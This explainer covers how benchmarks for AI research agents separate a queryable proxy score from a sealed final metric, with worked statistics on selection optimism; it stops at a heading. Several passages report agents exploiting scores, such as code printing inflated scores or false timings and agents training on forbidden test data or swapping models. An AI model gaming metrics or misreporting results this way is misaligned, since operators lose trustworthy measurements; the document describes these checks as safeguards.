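# Proxy metrics and sealed final metrics in benchmarks for AI research agents

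## What a visible proxy and a sealed final metric are

A benchmark for AI research agents gives an agent a machine-learning research task, usually to improve a model, and scores the outcome. Many of these benchmarks use two scores. The proxy metric is a score that takes little compute to produce and that the agent can query while it works. The final metric decides the result, and the benchmark's operators compute it only after the agent has stopped. The data and code behind the final metric make up the sealed evaluation, which the agent cannot query during its run. Because the agent uses the proxy metric to guide its work, its result depends partly on how closely the two metrics agree.

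The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) applies the term "research agent" to any system driven by a large language model that carries out at least one stage of research and chooses its own next action within that stage. Some of these agents only propose ideas. The question of proxies arises for those that write code and run experiments.

### The working loop

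In *autoresearch*, Karpathy (2026) has an agent repeatedly try to improve a small language model. The setup has three main files. The first contains the data preparation and evaluation code, which the agent must not change. The second, train.py, contains the model and its training procedure, and the agent may change anything in it. The third is a page of instructions written by a human. The agent edits train.py, trains the model for exactly five minutes, and measures validation bits per byte, which is roughly the average number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of text it did not train on. The agent keeps the edit if this number falls, discards it otherwise, and then starts again. Karpathy puts the pace at about twelve experiments an hour, or a hundred in a night.

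In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) ran this loop for 24 hours at a time. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 completed about 300 trials per run and lowered the score from about 0.991 to 0.977 on average.

Other loops follow the same cycle with stricter procedures. In *Agentic Autoresearch for Cell-Edge Power Control* (2026), the agent trains models that set transmitter power in a wireless network. Before each run, it must state a single hypothesis and the observation that would disprove it. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), an external evaluator measures every trial and adds the score, the timing and any failure to a shared record, which the next agent reads before it proposes a change.

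A benchmark also needs a submission step. Karpathy's loop ends in the morning with a log and, he hopes, a better model, which is not scored again. *ConflictGuide* (2026) describes a version of the loop rebuilt for formal comparison, in which the agent only proposes edits. A protected controller trains and evaluates the model, then keeps or rolls back each edit. At the end, the controller freezes the code, and the experimenters score it on data that nobody could use during the search.

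### Training, validation and test data

Machine learning researchers used a version of this arrangement long before agents, by splitting their data three ways. A model learns its parameters from the training data. Researchers use the validation data to compare candidates that differ in design or settings, since a score on the training data would favor whichever candidate had memorized most. They use the test data once, at the end, to estimate how well the chosen candidate does on examples that weren't used to build or choose it.

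Some authors swap the terms "validation" and "test", so it is safer to classify a data set by what its score influences than by its name. If an agent keeps or discards edits according to a score, the data behind that score are part of the search. For this reason, some designs split the visible data again into a search set, which guides the agent's edits, and a selection set, which is used once to choose which candidate to submit.

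### Why there are two signals

An agent needs a score to decide which edits to keep. The simplest design would be to let it query the final metric, but there are two objections to that.

One reason to use a proxy is that a full evaluation may take more computing time than the agent has for its whole exploration. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent four hours and then trains its submitted code for up to twelve. An agent that had to wait for the full measurement could not properly test even one idea, but with a score that arrives in minutes it can compare dozens.

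The other objection is that an agent can tune its work to any score it can query freely. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) shows that the problem starts as soon as a researcher tests a second classifier on the same test set. The researcher built the second classifier after seeing how the first one did, but the usual guarantees for a test score assume a classifier chosen without any contact with the test set. Strictly speaking, the data no longer counts as a test set. For a series of benchmark rounds, the textbook recommends keeping several test sets and demoting each one to a validation set after its round. Another textbook, *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), describes the situation as a closed feedback loop between the practitioner and the test set. An agent working at Karpathy's pace goes through that loop a hundred times in a night.

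If slow evaluation were the only problem, a benchmark would need a proxy but no seal, since the operators could let agents run the full evaluation and count the time against their limit. The risk that agents will tune their work to the final metric is enough to justify a seal, even when the full evaluation takes seconds. Competitions for people used the same split well before benchmarks for research agents did. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) studied more than a hundred contests on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. Entrants could check their progress against a public ranking during the contest, and a separate test set, used only once, decided the final order.

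### Four kinds of proxy

A proxy can differ from the final metric in various ways. A subsample proxy uses only part of the final data. For example, the agent might see 1,000 of the 5,000 questions that determine its final score. The two scores will agree to some extent because the visible questions count towards both. But the agent can also tune to those questions, which here make up a fifth of the final score.

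A fresh-sample proxy and the final metric use different examples of the same kind, drawn from the same source and scored by the same rule. Ordinary validation and test sets are related in this way. Because no example appears in both sets, a gain specific to the visible examples tends to disappear in the final score.

A cross-benchmark proxy comes from a different benchmark than the final metric, or measures a different quantity. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes how model builders often searched for image-recognition designs on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, and then scaled the promising ones up to ImageNet, which is much harder. In a molecule-generation task from Chi and colleagues, the two metrics measure different quantities. The agent sees how often its model's molecules are valid, distinct and new, while the final metric is the likelihood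 the model assigns to real molecules it has not seen.

A reduced-training proxy is a score from a shorter or smaller training run that stands in for the full one. Whether a score is a proxy depends on how it is used. Karpathy describes the aim of *autoresearch* as finding the best model that five minutes of training can produce, and the five-minute score measures that directly. The score becomes a proxy when someone applies the agent's edits to a run of several days. An edit that speeds up early learning may greatly improve the five-minute score but make no difference by the end of the longer run.

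These kinds can combine. A short training run scored on a different benchmark can mislead the agent in two ways, through the shorter run or the different benchmark, and a bad final result will not show which one caused it.

### Three meanings of "predicts"

The claim that a proxy predicts the final metric can mean three things. The two may agree in level, so that a candidate with 70 on one gets about 70 on the other. They may agree in rank, putting candidates in the same order even if the scores differ. Or they may agree about which candidates are best. An agent that submits a single candidate depends on this third kind of agreement, which does not follow from the other two.

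An invented example shows how much a proxy and the final metric can differ. An agent has trained five models to answer questions, and the table gives the percentage of questions each model answers correctly on the final metric and on two possible proxies.

| Candidate | Final metric | Proxy P | Proxy Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 66 | 74 | 50 |
| B | 70 | 73 | 52 |
| C | 61 | 65 | 35 |
| D | 55 | 58 | 40 |
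| E | 48 | 50 | 45 |

Proxy P appears to be much the better proxy because its scores are only 2 to 8 points too high and it orders nine of the ten possible pairs of candidates as the final metric does. This gives a rank correlation of 0.9, where 1 means identical order. However, the pair it reverses is the top two candidates, A and B. An agent that follows P therefore submits A, which has a final score of 66, even though it already had B, which has a final score of 70. This 4-point difference is the selection gap, which is the best final score among the agent's candidates minus the final score of the candidate that its proxy chose.

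Proxy Q's scores are up to 26 points too low. It ranks C, D and E in reverse order, so it orders only seven pairs correctly. Choosing by Q also selects B, with a selection gap of zero.

The same thing can happen inside the loop, one edit at a time. If the agent had built these models in order from E to A, using P as its guide, its log would show four improvements in a row, even though the last one lowered the final score by 4 points.

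A proxy can largely preserve the ranking of models without predicting their scores. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports that popular models rank largely the same on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet, while accuracy figures differ even between similar data sets. This supports using a proxy to compare established designs, but it is weaker evidence that a proxy can rank an agent's candidates late in its search, when they may differ by a single edit. Rank correlation can be high because the proxy orders the easy pairs correctly, even if it fails on the hard ones.

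In the main comparison by Ferreira and colleagues, the four best search methods finished with average scores between 0.9763 and 0.9785, a spread of 0.0022. For one of them, CMA-ES, a classical optimizer that uses no language model, the final score had a standard deviation of 0.0036 across three repeated searches. These are averages for whole methods, not scores for rival candidates within one search, but a proxy that could reliably distinguish 0.991 from 0.977 might still be useless for distinguishing the best candidates.

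### Four causes of disagreement

Candidate A scored 74 on proxy P and 66 on the final metric. A candidate's validation–test gap is its score on the visible data minus its score on the sealed data, so A's gap is 8 points. This gap could have arisen in at least four different ways.

A's lead over B on P could be sampling noise. If P has a hundred questions, A leads by only one, and B might well have led on another hundred of the same kind. Choosing the top scorer makes this worse, because a candidate is more likely to come top if it was lucky. The part of the winner's score that comes from luck is its selection optimism. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) illustrates this with a cartoon about jelly beans. If you test enough colours for a link with acne, one will eventually pass the usual threshold for statistical significance.

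Training also adds noise, because the same code run twice can produce models of different quality. *Agentic Autoresearch for Cell-Edge Power Control* measured this noise by repeating identical runs, and its agent keeps a change only if the score improves by more than 0.0005. That margin guards against variation between runs but not against luck in the choice of test cases, because the cases stay the same from run to run. The paper therefore reports figures from scoring the winning model once more, on a separate, independently generated set.

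An agent can also overfit adaptively, because it writes each candidate after seeing how the earlier ones scored, whereas the jelly-bean colours could all be listed before any were tested. Suppose it keeps every edit that gets one more question right and drops every edit that gets one fewer right. After a hundred rounds, the surviving code may contain many adjustments that suit only those hundred questions, even though the agent was only trying to improve the model. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, warn that repeated adaptive use of a holdout set (data kept back from training) can easily lead to overfitting to that set. How often this happens in practice, and how large the effect is, has to be measured.

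Or the two scores may measure different things. If P's questions are all algebra and the final set is half geometry, A may really be better at algebra but worse overall. This difference isn't due to chance, so adding more algebra questions to P would still favor A.

The remaining cause is exploitation, where the agent raises the proxy in a way that does not serve the task. For example, A's code might contain the answers to the visible questions. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* mentions programs that print a better score than they achieved or report a false running time, and its evaluators take all measurements outside the code that agents can edit. Exploitation differs from adaptive overfitting in how the agent raises the proxy, so the two can't be told apart by the size of the gap alone.

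Each cause calls for a different check. A fresh set of algebra questions would reveal luck and overfitting, but not the missing geometry. An outside evaluator stops a program from printing its own score, but it does not fix a flaw that the proxy and the final metric share, which would make both numbers wrong even though they agree.

The visible score alone can't show whether an algorithm is better or only fits the visible sample better, and experienced researchers can guess wrong too. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) reports on agents that worked with Quran recitation data. In a first study, the experimenters held no data back and found that they could not tell the two cases apart. They expected the solution from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to fail on new data, but when they tested it, its core algorithm transferred best of all.

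## How benchmark designers divide the two signals

Designers who keep a benchmark's final metric sealed have to decide who builds the visible proxy score, how often the agent can query it, and who chooses the candidate for final evaluation. Their papers are good evidence of these decisions, but much weaker evidence that an agent following the proxy will get a good final score. Showing this requires measuring the same candidates on both metrics.

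### Four hours of work, then a clean run

AI4AI-Bench, published in August 2026, consists of ten research repositories, each with a different kind of training algorithm for the agent to improve. Chi and colleagues give the agent four hours on one GPU. It can read and change the code, train models and query the proxy metric any number of times. In one task, a model learns to solve Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The agent trains the model with one script and scores it with another, called fast_eval.sh.

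When the four hours are up, the operators take only the agent's source code as its submission, not its trained weights, cached files or notes. They apply the agent's changes to a fresh copy of the repository and run the code from the beginning for up to twelve hours. They then score the resulting model outside the agent's workspace, using an evaluator they finalized before the first agent started.

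The score depends on a clean run of the submitted code, so a model that happened to turn out well during the four hours doesn't count. But an agent may submit a program it has never run at full length, and the proxy can't detect a failure that only appears at the end. In 11 of the 290 attempts, the agent submitted a complete change and the long run started but produced nothing the evaluator could score, most often because the code had not written a loadable model to disk.

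Chi and colleagues set the baseline by running the unmodified repository through the same procedure, with the same hardware, time limit and evaluator. A submission counts as an improvement only if it beats that result.

On the eight tasks that involve training, the operators score the three most recent checkpoints (saved copies of the model) and use the best score. This adds a selection step after the agent has stopped, so the best score may be partly due to luck. The operators score the baseline the same way, which removes much of this advantage from the comparison. Some may remain, because the agent's code controls when checkpoints are saved, and three very different checkpoints are more likely to produce a high score than three near-copies.

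Whatever data a proxy uses on these eight tasks, it may also be a reduced-training proxy, with a score that comes from much shorter training than the final run. The Sokoban instructions call for a recipe that makes good use of the long run. The repository's own recipe finishes in about 46 minutes, so an agent can test it in full, but an agent can't fully test a twelve-hour recipe in four hours.

### The ten pairs of metrics

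The proxies also differ in how their data relate to the final evaluation. The table pairs each proxy with its final metric, as Chi and colleagues describe them.

| Task | Proxy metric | Final metric | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a coding model | "Public" pass rate on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems | Pass rate on 175 LiveCodeBench problems, ten attempts each | Probably a subsample |
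| Training a Sokoban player | Solve rate on four public banks of boards | Solve rate on 512 held-out boards | Fresh sample |
| Distilling a math model | MATH-500, four answers per question | AIME 2024 and 2025, 60 questions, 32 answers each | Different benchmark |
| Training a reward model | 512 pairs of answers from RewardBench | All 2,985 pairs | Subsample |
| Preference optimization (DPO) | None named | Instruction-following on 413 held-out IFEval prompts | Unknown |
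| Fine-tuning an image generator | Aesthetic score of 64 generated images | Aesthetic score of 256 generated images | Fresh sample |
| Machine unlearning (NPO) | None named | Combined score for forgetting and remaining usefulness | Unknown |
| Generating molecules | Rates of valid, distinct and new molecules, multiplied | Negative log-likelihood of test molecules | Different quantity |
| Averaging image classifiers | Accuracy on 2,000 ImageNet-V2 images | Accuracy on all 10,000 images | Subsample |
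| Pruning a language model | Perplexity on WikiText-2 validation text | Perplexity on WikiText-2 test text | Fresh sample |

The pruning task has the most conventional arrangement. The agent sees perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, on one part of WikiText-2, and the operators compute the final perplexity on another. The image task uses 64 images for the agent's metric and 256 for the final one. The operators supply the final prompts and random starting points only at scoring, so the 64 images aren't a subsample of the 256, and the agent can't generate the final images in advance.

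The image task has a different weakness, which is that the repository trains the generator against a fixed aesthetic scorer and the final metric is also an aesthetic score. New prompts can show whether a gain carries over to other images, but not whether people would find the images better. Chi and colleagues also report how well images match their prompts and how much they differ from each other.

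In the math task, the proxy and final metrics differ in their questions, the number of answers per question, and the maximum answer length. The proxy uses four answers to each of 500 questions (2,000 in total), while the final metric uses 32 answers to each of 60 questions (1,920 in total). The proxy therefore doesn't save work by using fewer answers, but it does cut each answer off earlier, after 12,288 tokens (word pieces) instead of 31,744. A change that makes the model reason for longer could run into the proxy's limit and still help on the final metric.

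On the molecule task, the likelihood of validation molecules may be a better guide for the agent than the official proxy. The repository already computes it, and it is the same quantity as the final metric, measured on different data. Chi and colleagues describe it as the link between the proxy and the final metric.

The designers name no proxy for two tasks, although their general protocol includes one for every task. One of these tasks is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They call the 413 final prompts "held-out", which suggests that the agent can test its model on other prompts, but they don't describe any.

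The other is NPO, or negative preference optimization, used here to make a model forget selected training data. The agent can use a published reference result and the training portion of the data. The final score also depends on a second reference that the operators add only at scoring, so the agent couldn't compute that score even if it measured both forgetting and usefulness. It isn't clear which number, if any, the agent sees instead of the final score.

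### Separating access and separating samples

Chi and colleagues distinguish the proxy from the final metric by access and timing, not by separate samples. The agent can't run the final evaluation, and the operators run it only once the code can no longer change. But on some tasks the agent can see part of the data that the final evaluation uses. They claim in the introduction that the data behind the final measurement is never available during the four hours. This can't be right for the two proxies that are clearly subsamples of that data, since the agent can query 512 of the 2,985 answer pairs (about 17%) and 2,000 of the 10,000 images.

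The overlap has a limited and predictable effect on the final score. For the image classifiers,

final accuracy = 0.2 × accuracy on the visible images + 0.8 × accuracy on the others.

If an agent finds a combination of models that raises accuracy by five points on the visible images and not at all on the rest, its final accuracy rises by one point. In a benchmark that used separate samples for the two metrics, its final accuracy would not rise.

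Chi and colleagues say the visible and final cases overlap because a full evaluation takes a lot of resources. That explains why the proxy is small, but not why the visible cases count again in the final score. The operators could have left out the 2,000 visible images and computed the final score on the other 8,000. They didn't need the full set to compare results with published scores, because the benchmark measures its own baseline.

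A benchmark can also do the opposite, hiding the final examples but letting the agent query the final score. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) describes such a setup for tasks from MLS-Bench, where an agent improves one component of a machine-learning system. The agent runs a script that applies the same grading steps as the final verifier and returns a combined score across all data sets, including hidden ones. The agent can't read the hidden data, but it can still overfit to them by adapting its work to the scores.

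### Who builds the proxy and who picks the submission

Some designers build the proxy themselves and don't let the agent choose its submission. Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) did this in *FML-bench* to compare search strategies, such as trying one edit at a time or exploring many branches at once. If each agent had its own code editor and validation split, a better result might have nothing to do with its strategy. In the benchmark's 18 tasks, each agent decides what to try next, and shared software edits the code, runs the experiment and displays the validation score. After 100 validation runs, the software picks the version with the best validation score and tests it once on held-out data.

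This protocol makes the comparison fair, but it prevents agents from using good judgment in some cases. For example, an agent that suspects its top score was due to luck can't choose a simpler version that scored almost as well.

Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam* (September 2026) also selects by validation score, but throughout the run. The benchmark has 29 tasks and gives an agent 24 hours and unlimited submissions for each. The operators copy each submission into a fresh container, separate from the agent's workspace, and return a validation score. They also score each submission that sets a new validation record on hidden tests, but don't show the agent the result.

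The ranking uses the hidden scores from the whole run. Bespoke Labs convert each one to a reward on a common scale, which normally starts at 0 for a trivial baseline, and average the rewards over time:

AUARC = Σ rᵢΔtᵢ / T

Here rᵢ is the agent's hidden reward during interval i, Δtᵢ is the length of that interval, and T is the length of the run. The abbreviation stands for "area under the autoresearch curve". If an agent's hidden reward is 0.2 for the first six hours and 0.5 for the remaining eighteen, its result is (0.2 × 6 + 0.5 × 18) / 24 = 0.425. If it makes the same improvement after eighteen hours, its result is only 0.275. The hidden reward can also fall during a run, because a submission with the best validation score so far may do worse on the hidden tests than the one it replaces.

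*MLRC-Bench* (2025), which draws on machine-learning research competitions, supplies the development and test data but lets the agent choose what to submit. It uses the competition's original test set where possible. Otherwise, it splits the development data into new development and test portions, then reruns the best human solution, if it is available, on the new test portion so that agents and humans are tested on the same data.

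In other benchmarks, the agent has to build the proxy too. *MLE-bench* (2024) uses 75 Kaggle competitions, in which human entrants could often make up to five submissions a day and get a score for each. *MLE-bench* gives agents unlimited use of a tool that checks whether a submission is valid but doesn't score it. To get a score, an agent has to hold back some of its training data and test on that.

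The final test data may come from the same source as the agent's training data. Many competitions never released their private test sets, so benchmark designers made new ones from the public training data, typically reserving 10% of it according to *AceGRPO* (2026), a paper on training agents for this kind of work. If the agent then holds back a random portion of the rest, it has a fresh-sample proxy. A careless split, such as one that puts pictures of the same patient on both sides, gives it a worse proxy.

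*AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) reveals a little more to the agent. The agent gets labeled training data, the test inputs without their labels, and the scoring code, so it knows exactly how the operators will calculate the score and can apply the same calculation to its own validation split. It has 24 hours to write code that trains a model and to submit a file of predictions. The operators seal only the test labels, and copies of those labels exist outside their control because the tasks use published data sets.

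The validation score is optional on this benchmark, as Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Research Preference Models*. They used AIRA-dojo, a search program that directs a language model to write and revise candidate solutions. AIRA-dojo builds on the candidate with the highest validation score and, at the end, submits the highest scorer from the whole search, but the benchmark requires neither rule. Two agents with the same language model could therefore get different results because one validated more carefully.

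Whether that is a flaw depends on what the benchmark is for. Choosing a reliable validation set is part of a researcher's job, and a benchmark that supplies one can't test that skill. But when the agent builds its own, a poor final score is harder to interpret. The agent may have lacked good ideas, or it may have discarded a good one because of a noisy or badly chosen split. Zou and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by giving all agents the same split.

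Agents can build their own proxy even when the benchmark supplies one. Bespoke Labs found that two Claude models sometimes tested several variants on their own validation data before submitting one. In those cases, the official validation score was a second filter, and the number of submissions understates how many ideas the models tried.

### Letting the agent run the final evaluator

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a target benchmark, ten hours on one GPU, and a small language model that has had only its initial training. The agent can query the target benchmark at any time through a script called evaluate.py, so the proxy and the final metric are not kept fully separate. An option in the script limits the test to a few questions, which gives the agent a quick subsample proxy.

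Rank and colleagues call the final evaluation a held-out test set, but they mainly restrict training. An agent may look at the test questions and measure its model on them, but may not train on them. In one published run, an agent working on programming problems tested the original model on 20 of them, and it solved none. The agent's last test, on 150 problems, gave 37.3%, the same figure the paper reports as the run's result.

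A second language-model agent enforces the rules by checking the submitted code for signs of forbidden training data or a substituted model. If it finds any, the run gets the score of the original, untrained model. Agents did break the rules, in ways similar to other cases of exploiting a score.

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) also lets the agent call the grader during its run. It takes five papers from 2025 conferences and removes the method each paper proposed, but keeps the data, baselines and evaluation scripts. The agent tries to beat the baselines, and the paper's own result serves as a reference that is easy to compare against because the evaluation is the same. After the run, an inspection agent searches the logs and file changes for tampering, leaked data or results written directly into the code.

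*DeltaML-Bench* (2026) also lets the agent make scoring queries. The scoring program calls an evaluation function from the agent's own code and calculates the improvement over a baseline. Because the agent can affect that function, the designers apply several validation checks before they accept the final score.

The advantage of an open evaluator is that a proxy measuring something else can't mislead the agent. But these safeguards mainly detect cheating, and would not catch an agent that followed the rules, tried fifty training recipes and kept the one that happened to suit the test questions. To detect that, the operators would need another test set that the agent had never queried.

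Benchmark papers often include a table comparing them with their predecessors, but these tables can omit whether an agent can run the final scorer. Garikaparthi and colleagues compare many benchmarks by features such as running time, cost and computing needs. Zou and colleagues compare seven by whether they control the agent's software and record its search. Both tables include RE-Bench, a set of seven hand-made research tasks, but neither has a column showing whether agents can run its final scorer.

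### Query limits and feedback

Designers also control how much an agent can learn from the visible score. They can limit the number of queries, the time available, or what each answer contains.

| Benchmark | Limit on the run | Limit on queries | What the agent gets back |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI4AI-Bench | 4 hours | None | Proxy score |
| FML-bench | 100 validation runs | 100 | Main validation score, which direction is better, any broken constraint |
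| AutoResearchExam | 24 hours | None | Validation score, errors, program output, time left |
| *MLE-bench* | 24 hours | None | Whether the file is valid, with an error message if not |
| PostTrainBench | 10 hours | None stated | Score on all or some of the target questions |
| ResearchGym | 12 to 24 hours | None stated | Score for each part of the task |
| MLS-Bench with the added script | Time budget | None stated | Combined score, average for each metric, any edit outside the permitted lines |

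Most of these benchmarks use a time limit to restrict queries, so the number of queries an agent can make depends on how long each one takes. Chi and colleagues ran several models at different reasoning settings, which control how much a model thinks before it acts. In the configurations that used Codex, the median number of evaluations in four hours was 4 at the lowest setting and 16 at the highest. An agent that sees its score only four times has little opportunity to overfit to it.

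But an agent can change how long a query takes. On the task of averaging image classifiers, the supplied evaluation took about 190 seconds, which allows roughly 75 queries in four hours. One agent kept the models and the visible images in GPU memory and reduced the time to 0.38 seconds, enough for almost 38,000 queries in the same period. The agent could also adjust each model's weight using the gradient of the error on the visible images. When queries are unlimited, the amount of tuning against the proxy therefore varies widely with the task and the agent's engineering.

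Zou and colleagues count validation runs instead. An agent can think for as long as it likes between runs without using up its allowance. The allowance caps how many times the agent can see the official score, and writing a faster program doesn't raise that cap. A small adjustment uses as much of the allowance as a completely new method, since each takes one run to test.

The level of detail in the feedback also matters. An agent can use a single accuracy figure to see which of two candidates did better. With results for individual cases, it can see where the weaker one failed, which helps it diagnose a real fault but also makes it easier to fix only those cases. Under the Sokoban task's instructions, the agent should keep the result for every public board and treat small differences with caution, because the training and the boards both vary by chance.

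Those instructions include some final scores. The untrained model solves 60 of the 512 held-out boards, and the repository's own method solves 87. The agent knows which scores it has to beat, but it can't compare them directly with its own proxy scores because the public boards may be easier or harder. Chi and colleagues therefore tell it to compare public results only with public results. Designers can disclose baseline scores like these without letting the agent test new candidates on the sealed evaluation.

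### Which scores the benchmarks record

To test whether a proxy predicts the final metric, a researcher needs both scores for the same candidates. The result tables for AI4AI-Bench contain only final scores. Chi and colleagues have released the tasks, the evaluators and every scored submission, but the submissions are source code, which does not by itself show the scores the agent saw while writing it. A researcher could rerun the code and measure it on both metrics, which would take up to twelve GPU hours for each submission that trains a model.

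The paper reports a few proxy scores, mostly from the agent with the fast evaluation. That agent compared five ways of using the 72 image classifiers on the visible images. A plain average of all 72, the repository's own method, got 68.80% right. The best method got 70.25%, and the next best got 70.20%, a difference of one image in 2,000. The plain average scores 68.6% on the full set of 10,000 images, so its proxy score is close to its final score.

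The paper doesn't identify this agent's final score, but every submission that produced a result on the task scored at least 69.2%, 0.6 points above the baseline. If the agent submitted one of its five methods, it gained at most 1.45 points on the visible images. These make up a fifth of the final set, so they could account for only about 0.3 points of its final gain, and at least some of the improvement must have come from images it had not seen. This is encouraging, but it is one run on a task whose proxy is a subsample of the final set, and it isn't evidence about using MATH-500 to choose a model for AIME.

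Two of the other protocols record more. Zou and colleagues have a validation score and a test score for the winner of each run, so they can calculate the gap between the two. Bespoke Labs have both scores for every submission that set a new best validation score, so they can also see whether the test score rose or fell as the validation score improved.

Neither protocol includes a hidden score for the candidates that the proxy rejected. If an agent's best idea came second on the validation data, the selection gap can't be measured unless the operators also run the sealed evaluation on the discarded candidates.

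## What statistics predicts about choosing by a proxy

Benchmarks rarely record final scores for the candidates an agent rejected, but a short calculation can estimate how much luck contributed to the chosen candidate's proxy score. It uses the number of test cases behind the proxy, the number of candidates, and how much the candidates differ in quality. The reward-model task in AI4AI-Bench is a useful example because Chi and colleagues give the sample sizes for both the proxy and the final metric. A reward model scores two answers to the same question and should give the better one the higher score. The final metric uses 2,985 pairs of answers, and the agent can test its model on 512 of them.

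### The error in a single score

Suppose a model picks the better answer in a proportion p of all pairs of this kind. Each pair adds 1 to its count of correct answers with probability p and 0 otherwise, which has a variance of p(1 − p). Averaging over n independent pairs divides the variance by n, and the square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the true one:

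SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With a true accuracy of 75% and 512 pairs, the standard error is √(0.1875 / 512) = 0.019, or 1.9 percentage points. About one score in three will miss the true value by more than that. On all 2,985 pairs, the standard error is 0.8 points. Halving it takes four times as many pairs, because it shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs.

The formula assumes independent test cases. The 2,000 answers behind the math proxy in AI4AI-Bench are not independent, because all four attempts at a hard question will tend to fail. The proxy's standard error is therefore larger than the formula gives for n = 2,000.

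### The luck of the winner

Now suppose the agent writes 16 candidates, which was the median number of evaluations per run for Codex at its highest reasoning setting. All 16 have a true accuracy of 75%, and their errors on the 512 pairs are independent. The agent submits the one with the highest score, which on average will be

75 + m₁₆ × SE

where m₁₆ is the expected maximum of 16 random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its value is about 1.77, so the winner reads 1.77 × 1.9 = 3.4 points too high. This is its selection optimism, and the agent sees a score of 78.4 for a model that is no better than the other fifteen.

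Some of this luck carries over to the final score because the visible pairs make up 17% of the final set. On the other 2,473 pairs, the winner should get 75% like any other candidate, so its expected final score is 0.17 × 78.4 + 0.83 × 75 = 75.6. Luck adds about 0.6 points to this score, and the validation–test gap is 2.8 points. If the final metric used only new pairs, the gap would be 3.4 points.

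The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of candidates.

| Equally good candidates | Luck in the winner's proxy score (points) | Luck left in its final score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| 16 | 3.4 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 6.2 | 1.1 |

Selection optimism grows slowly, roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates. Going from one candidate to 16 increases it more than going from 16 to 1,000.

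A measured selection gap is also partly due to luck. If the operators scored all 16 candidates on the full set, the best final score would be about 76.4, only because the full set also has sampling error. They would record a selection gap of about 0.8 points even though the agent had no better candidate to choose.

These figures assume that the candidates are equally good, that the agent wrote them all before seeing any scores, and that the only noise comes from the choice of test pairs. In practice, training adds more noise. If identical code produced models whose scores varied by one point, the total error in a proxy score would rise from 1.9 to about 2.2 points.

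The assumption of independent errors probably matters most. An agent's candidates are often edits of the same program, so they mostly get the same pairs right. If the 512 pairs happen to be easy, every candidate benefits equally. Only the pairs on which two candidates disagree can change their order. Two independent models with 75% accuracy would disagree on 37.5% of pairs. If the agent's candidates disagree on only 10%, the winner's advantage from luck is multiplied by √(10 / 37.5), which reduces it from 3.4 points to about 1.7.

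### When the candidates really differ

An agent searches because some candidates may be better than others. Suppose the candidates' true accuracies have a mean of 75% and a standard deviation of 2 points. That spread is plausible for the task. Of the 29 final scores that Chi and colleagues report, 23 lie between 71.5 and 75.8, although these come from submissions in separate runs, which may differ more than candidates within one run.

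A proxy score is now the sum of a candidate's quality and its sampling error. If the two are independent, their variances add, so proxy scores have a standard deviation of √(2² + 1.9²) = 2.8 points. The correlation between the proxy score and true accuracy is

ρ = σ / √(σ² + SE²) = 2 / 2.8 = 0.72

where σ is the standard deviation of true accuracy. The winner of 16 should score 1.77 × 2.8 = 4.9 points above the average candidate. If quality and error are both normally distributed, the real share of that lead is ρ², or 52%. The agent sees a gain of 4.9 points and gets a real gain of about 2.6.

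The remaining 2.3 points are luck, less than the 3.4 points among equally good candidates because quality now partly determines which one wins. The gain in the final score on all 2,985 pairs would be about 3.0 points, since that score still includes a little of the luck.

The real gain also equals m × ρ × σ, where m is again the expected maximum for the number of candidates. With a perfect proxy, ρ would be 1 and the agent would gain 3.5 points by choosing the best of the 16. With the noisy proxy, it gains about one point less. A proxy can therefore be well worth using even when it overstates an improvement by almost a factor of two.

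Shared errors also help here. If candidates disagree on only 10% of pairs, the noise in their ranking falls to about 1 point and the correlation within the run rises from 0.72 to about 0.90. This is why comparing two candidates on the same test cases is more reliable than their separate standard errors suggest.

### More questions or the right questions

Adding test cases reduces sampling error, so a subsample proxy's correlation with true accuracy rises towards 1. Its correlation with the final score is slightly higher, 0.78 for the 512 pairs, because the two scores share data. That correlation reaches exactly 1 when the proxy includes every final pair.

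A cross-benchmark proxy has a lower ceiling. Suppose the ability that the proxy measures has a correlation of r with the ability behind the final metric. Then, if sampling error is independent of both abilities,

correlation with the final ability = r × σ / √(σ² + SE²)

where σ and SE now refer to the proxy's own benchmark. More questions push the last part of the formula to 1 and leave r where it was. The table uses the same 2-point spread and 75% accuracy as before, with r = 0.8 as an invented value.

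| Test cases behind the proxy | Correlation when the proxy measures the final ability | Correlation when r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| 512 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 2,000 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.80 |

In this example, 2,000 questions from the other benchmark are as useful as 512 from the right one, and even an unlimited number would be no more useful than about 830 from the right one. A designer who finds a disappointing correlation should therefore check whether sampling error or a difference in the abilities tested is limiting it before enlarging the proxy.

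The value of r also depends on which candidates the designer compares, and it could be much lower among late candidates that differ by one edit.

### Candidates written after seeing earlier scores

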